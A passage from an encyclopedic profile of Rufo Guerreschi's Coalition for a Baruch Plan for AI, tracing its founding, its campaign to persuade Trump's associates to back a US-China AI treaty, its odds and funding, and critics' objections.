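The April appeal had created a loose alliance called the Coalition for the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative. Members agreed with the appeal's text and promised to promote it as far as they could, but they took on no legal obligation and could leave at any time. The forty signatories included Guerreschi, the international lawyer Richard Falk, the former Italian defence minister Elisabetta Trenta and Marco Landi, a former president of Apple.

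Guerreschi closed the appeal on 1 July 2024 and replaced the alliance with the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI. In *Announcement of the Coalition for a Baruch Plan of AI* he called it the new main vehicle for the Initiative's aims and methods, open to NGOs first and states later. Elsewhere he dates the announcement to September. The Coalition launched publicly on 18 December 2024.

He counts six founding partners. The Trustless Computing Association's *Partners* lists five besides the association itself:

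- The World Federalist Movement, whose working group on AI Robert Whitfield chairs.
- PauseAI, Joep Meindertsma's international campaign to halt the development of the most powerful AI.
- AItreaty.org, Tolga Bilge's open letter for an AI treaty, which hundreds of experts had signed.
- The International Congress for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence, which Wendell Wallach of the Carnegie Council had co-led.
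- The European Center for Peace and Development, a teaching and research institution with UN links.

The number makes the alliance look broader than it was. AItreaty.org had not yet become an organisation, the International Congress was dormant, and Wallach already sat on the association's board. The World Federalist Movement and PauseAI were the important additions, because both had members and campaigning experience. PauseAI confirms the partnership in *CBPAI*, a post to its supporters, where it describes itself as a member and asks for volunteers to help set up the organisation and its communications.

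Others also looked to the Baruch Plan for lessons. In his October 2023 call, Guerreschi cited a study of its history by Allan Dafoe, who worked on the governance of advanced AI at Google DeepMind. In June 2024 he proposed that Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most prominent scientists to warn about AI, work with political scientists to write an equivalent of the Acheson-Lilienthal report. None of the three signed the April appeal or appears on his list of partners.

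The Coalition began on volunteer work. In the Manifund application, Guerreschi lists about 1,800 hours from thirteen people, including 750 from him, and about $4,200 of their own money. By then he counted ten NGOs and more than thirty advisers, team members and volunteers, and the projected cost of the laboratory he proposed had grown to "several hundred billion dollars". He asked for enough to support one full-time worker and about $400 a month for digital services, but the application raised nothing.

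*Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI*, which Guerreschi posted on the AI safety forum LessWrong on 30 January 2025, kept the constituent assembly but adapted it for "geopolitical realism" by giving the United States, China and other powerful states more say in drafting the treaty and a larger share of AI's benefits. He still opposed leaving the drafting to Washington and Beijing, because outsiders could not judge their progress until they published a text, and because other states would resist strict controls they had not helped to write. But he now gave Donald Trump and Xi Jinping a central role, arguing that if they succeeded, both would go down in history as the greatest statesmen ever.

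## The campaign to persuade Trump's circle, and his present role, 2025 to 2026

At the beginning of 2025 Guerreschi was counting on a critical mass of smaller states to help design and launch the treaty process. By early September he was raising money for a plan to persuade about a dozen people whom Donald Trump might listen to on AI. He later described the change to donors on Manifund as "a major strategic pivot from broad state engagement to targeted influencer persuasion". He calls the treaty he hopes to achieve this way "the Deal of the Century".

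Guerreschi's *Persuading Trump of a Proper US-China-Led AI Treaty* (2026), a post on LessWrong, gives his reasons for the campaign. He argues that a perfectly safe AI would do little good unless every leading laboratory in the world had to adopt the same methods, and that only a treaty could make them. The treaty would not matter without the United States and China, even if a hundred nations signed it. He thinks the two countries would have to lead it together, because Xi Jinping is unlikely to accept a treaty led by others and Trump surely won't. Xi has called for global AI governance since 2023, so in his view The obstacle is Trump. Several people Trump trusts are worried about AI. Guerreschi wrote in September 2025 that if three or four of them united, they would persuade Trump, and Xi would then follow.

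Guerreschi's claim about the two superpowers is well supported. His constituent assembly needed them just as much and had no good way to bring them in. His claim about Xi is weaker, because a government can favour "global AI governance" and still refuse to let foreign inspectors into its data centres or to give up systems it hopes to build. Stalin's 1946 offer of inspection had a similar limitation. Guerreschi treats China's consent as nearly settled and directs most of his effort at Americans.

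Guerreschi argues that Trump has motives to pursue a treaty because he likes making deals, wants a legacy (Guerreschi promises one "worth 100 Nobel Peace Prizes") and had an approval rating of 35–40%. Guerreschi also cites polling in which 77% of American voters support a strong international AI treaty, though the figure doesn't show how many would change their vote over it. He also emphasizes the coincidence that Trump was born on the day Baruch presented his plan.

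### The Strategic Memo

The Coalition's main product is its Strategic Memo. Guerreschi had a 70-page analysis of the people around Trump in September 2025, and he had published a 356-page version by 30 December. He calls it "an operational playbook" for a persuasion campaign. By his count, more than 170 pages are psychological profiles. The profiles cover at least fourteen people, including Vice President JD Vance, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, the investor Peter Thiel, Pope Leo XIV, and the AI company heads Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk.

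To build a profile, the Coalition collects a person's articles, interviews and videos. Guerreschi gives the total as 517 items in one place and 667 sources in another. The Coalition uses this material to work out what the person wants, believes and expects of AI, and which argument for a treaty would appeal to them. It then puts that argument in a letter written for that person and looks for someone who can make an introduction. In the last stage, three or four of the targets would privately agree to approach Trump together and present the treaty as his signature achievement and as "peace through strength".

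The Memo's central finding is that most of these people share religious or otherwise "non-secular" humanist values and are privately uncomfortable with an unrestrained race to Superintelligence. But public interviews are poor evidence of private discomfort, particularly interviews with company heads, who have an interest in how the public sees AI. People who dislike the race may also still be determined to win it. Guerreschi also put the Memo online, so Vance's or Altman's staff can read how he plans to persuade the two men.

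Thirteen of the pages deal with enforcement mechanisms meant to prevent both Superintelligence and a global dictatorship. These mechanisms matter a great deal to Guerreschi's case because he thinks a treaty would be good only if it achieved all his aims for it. If Trump were won over by appeals to his vanity, he might sign a much weaker treaty, or one that simply divided control of AI between Washington and Beijing.

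### The odds he gave

In the September 2025 appeal, Guerreschi estimated that the campaign had a 5–15% chance of influencing Trump, and that Trump, once influenced, had a 10–30% chance of succeeding. He put the combined chance at 1–3%. Multiplying his estimates gives a wider range, 0.5–4.5%, although multiplying their midpoints gives 2%, the centre of his range.

He did not base the inputs on the results of similar campaigns. Readers can roughly check the first input, because he named eight people, from Vance and Altman to the podcaster Joe Rogan, and thought three or four of them would be enough. If three are always enough and the eight decide independently, each needs about an 11% chance of joining for the campaign to have a 5% chance, and about 17 or 18% for it to have a 15% chance. Those are high odds of getting a vice president or a pope to join a private approach to the president at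 the request of an organisation with one full-time worker. The eight aren't really independent, since the first to join might bring in others, but someone still has to persuade the first.

The second input has to account for four hurdles. Xi must agree, negotiators must settle a text, the US Senate would probably have to approve it by a two-thirds vote, and inspectors must be able to detect violations. If each were 50% likely, all four together would be about 6% likely, which is below the bottom of his range.

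Guerreschi called the campaign's expected value "essentially infinite" because the treaty might prevent human extinction. But if the payoff is infinite, a plan with a one-in-a-billion chance of success is worth as much as a plan with a one-in-two chance, so expected value can't help a donor choose between them. He also applied the idea inconsistently. He gave conventional advocacy a 0.1% chance of success and called its expected value "near zero", then wrote that his own campaign would beat almost any alternative even with a 0.1% chance.

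If the payoff is very large but finite, the comparison depends on cost and probability. He estimated that conventional advocacy would cost $10 million to $100 million and his own plan $100,000 to $500,000. His plan comes out far ahead on those figures, but only because he guessed that a small private campaign is at least ten times as likely to work as a large public one. He also left out the chance that the campaign would help produce a bad treaty.

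### The October 2025 tour and the critics on LessWrong

Guerreschi had warned donors that the Coalition would shut down without $60,000 by 25 September. It received $10,000 in October and carried on. That month he made what he calls the first US Persuasion Tour, through the San Francisco Bay Area and Washington. He expected 15 to 20 contacts and reports making more than 85, including 23 officials at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of these officials were senior advisers to two of his targets. The Coalition also delivered letters by hand to staff at the three companies. He puts the cost at about $180 per "high-value meeting".

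His accounts differ in detail. In an update written a few weeks earlier, he reports at least 26 meetings with laboratory staff, perhaps because he met some people twice. On Manifund he reports 18 "national security establishment engagements" in Washington, but on LessWrong he lists eight national security contacts and four intelligence officials. He calls the 85 "contacts" in one account and "meetings" in the other. A contact could be an hour's discussion or a few words at a reception. He names none of the 85 and does not report that any of them committed to supporting the treaty.

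Readers of his LessWrong post raised objections that apply to the whole strategy. One argued that Trump, given his record, would probably keep rejecting treaties and cooperation, and that anyone who wants sensible AI policy should work to remove him from office. "Like it or not our future is in his hands," Guerreschi replied. He said removal was very unlikely and would only make Vance president, which he thought would suit the plan even better.

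The same reader said that people committed to accelerating AI pay for Trump's AI policy, and that the Coalition could never match their money. Guerreschi answered that Trump has motives besides money, and pointed to a list of 22 reasons why Trump might be persuaded, including that a president with approval around 36% needs a dramatic success. The reader compared this to betting on a gambler because he is about to lose his house, even though his losses are evidence of how he bets. Guerreschi maintained that low ratings would make Trump more open to trusted advisers with a good plan.

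The critic has the stronger argument. A list of motives shows that Trump could gain from a treaty, but the companies and investors who oppose one can also offer him gains, and they already have his attention. Still, the prediction that Trump would refuse all cooperation was too strong, as his meeting with Xi a few months later showed.

Another reader liked the idea and planned to donate, but worried that the team was "odd and not-well-connected", and so badly suited to persuading important people. Guerreschi replied that he had grown up among the very wealthy in Italy and Miami Beach and knew how to behave in such circles. He cited the tour, contacts at the Vatican and near Trump's Mar-a-Lago home in Florida, and a direct relationship with the head of policy at a leading AI company. "Constraint isn't access—it's operational capacity," he wrote. The tour shows that he can get conversations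 with staff, but the strategy depends on winning over their superiors. He has also proposed using AI tools to turn the Memo into personalised outreach at ten to fifty times the present scale, which would fit poorly with an approach that relies on personal trust.

### Letters and roundtables in 2026

Guerreschi planned 2026 around the first of four expected meetings between Trump and Xi, then due in April. He wanted a second tour, through Washington, the Mar-a-Lago area and Rome, and five to eight substantive meetings with the influencers themselves. To fund this, he asked for $100,000 to $400,000 by the end of February. The money didn't come, and Guerreschi mentions neither a second tour nor any such meeting in his later updates.

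The presidents met in Beijing in mid-May. On 12 May, the day before Trump's visit began, Guerreschi published an open letter telling him that he could strike the AI deal of the century. Later that month, Pope Leo presented an encyclical on AI alongside a co-founder of Anthropic, and the Coalition published an essay on a possible alliance between the Vatican and the company.

He had also planned a symposium in Rome. The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI's draft programme, *The ASI Race*, gives a tentative date of 18 June at Palazzo Falletti. Speakers were to discuss whether the Vatican could help lead the way to a treaty and whether the United States and China could both sign one. In March the Coalition had not yet confirmed a partner, and the programme listed the follow-up working sessions for 4 and 5 June, two weeks before the symposium. The symposium probably did not take place, since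 Guerreschi did not mention it when he listed his next steps for donors around the start of June, or in the autumn.

One of those next steps was a September roundtable in Washington, which he hoped would attract people from the State Department, the Commerce Department or the White House science office. He reports that it took place, and that what he learned there led him to relaunch the series as private Consultations on what a US-China treaty should look like. He does not say who attended or what he learned. He now counts "working channels" to four of the twelve power brokers on his list, without defining the term. Version 3.0 of the Memo, due in January, was still in draft.

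### The US-China dialogue

Trump and Xi reached a limited agreement on AI in May. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry announced the two governments would set up a dialogue on AI. Their last direct talks on AI safety had taken place in May 2024. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, ranked the planned talks on "AI protocols" among the summit's three most important achievements. Semafor was more sceptical about how much the two sides had agreed in Beijing, and reported that Trump had invited Xi to the White House in September.

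Analysts expected the dialogue to produce much less than Guerreschi wants. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recommended a modest exchange of technical practices that would exclude negotiation and any discussion of export controls. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* predicts that the process will take at least one to two years and will not end in a single arms-control treaty. It adds that Beijing still has no body with clear authority to evaluate the risks of the most advanced AI, which complicates the claim that only Trump stands in the way. In early September, the Center for American Progress expected officials from both countries to meet later that month. It urged them to discuss the loss of control over advanced models, but cautioned against expecting a treaty.

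No evidence connects the dialogue with Guerreschi's campaign. His letter came out a day before the visit, when the agenda was presumably settled, and he claims no credit for the result in his updates.

### Other people making the same case

Guerreschi tells funders that almost nobody else does the political work needed for an AI treaty, which he calls "a nearly empty niche." In September 2025 he went further and said that no organisation was targeting Trump's inner circle on AI.

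The pitch had already appeared in print. *America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, April 2025) argued that an "AI deal" with China could define Trump's legacy. *The AI Deal of the Century* (RealClearWire, July 2025), an opinion piece, appealed to his hopes of a Nobel Peace Prize and urged him to prevent a race with China to dangerous superintelligence.

By May 2026 people with far better standing among Trump's supporters than Guerreschi were urging Trump to talk to China about AI. The America First Policy Institute's *President Trump's AI Leadership is winning support* cited a poll in which 77% backed a deal with China to stop terrorists using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Beall (2026), the Pentagon's first director of AI strategy and policy and now president of the AI Policy Network, urged Trump to leave Beijing with a mandate for a framework on AI weapons and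 runaway AI. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Tech insiders are building bunkers* called for a strong international agreement when Xi came to Washington.

Others have done more detailed work on the treaty itself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement, from November 2025, would halt the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades, and includes a plan to reach that point in stages. The drafters concede that the US would give up its lead and that verification might leak sensitive information. *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* proposes a treaty that would restrict development only if models came close to posing a global threat.

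So the niche is fairly crowded, but few others combine Guerreschi's aim with his method. Beall, for example, wants the United States to "compete without restraint" above a minimum level of safety, whereas Guerreschi wants a ban on Superintelligence and is trying to win over the president's associates one by one. The combination may be rare because others have overlooked it, as he believes, or because they think it is unlikely to work.

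### His present role

Guerreschi now calls himself Executive Director of the Coalition. He still used the title of President in a forum profile from March 2026, but nothing suggests that the job changed. The Coalition is an Italian non-profit, registered as an *ente del Terzo settore* (third-sector body). Its fiscal sponsor, the American organisation Anti Entropy, uses its own charitable status to receive donations for the Coalition. Guerreschi is the only full-time worker. He has a part-time chief operating officer and no office, and says a head of policy is ready to join when there is money.

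The Coalition spends about $7,500 a month. Guerreschi's current Manifund page lists $70,000 received in total, made up of $60,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in February 2025 and $10,000 from Ryan Kidd, given through Manifund in October 2025. Kidd promised to explain his decision publicly, and a year later Guerreschi was still asking him to. Around June 2026, Guerreschi reported another award of $45,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The $70,000 total excludes this award, perhaps because the money had not arrived when he wrote the page.

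Even $115,000 would last only about fifteen months at the present rate of spending, and the first grant came 22 months ago, so he must have spent less in some months or found money elsewhere. He describes "recurrent and extended funding gaps" and says that fundraising and overheads take up far too much of his time.

The fund's announcements don't settle the matter. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) and *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) don't name the Coalition or the Trustless Computing Association, but both list only most of the year's recommendations, and the $45,000 award came later. The 2025 list does show how small the Coalition is beside other groups, with $1.6 million recommended for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, most of it on condition that other donors match it.

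Guerreschi is asking for $30,000 to cover the next 90 days and about $800,000 for the following 18 months. The larger sum would raise monthly spending about sixfold. In mid-2026 he was considering having another organisation take over the Coalition and its staff. The campaign seems to have received no independent press coverage.
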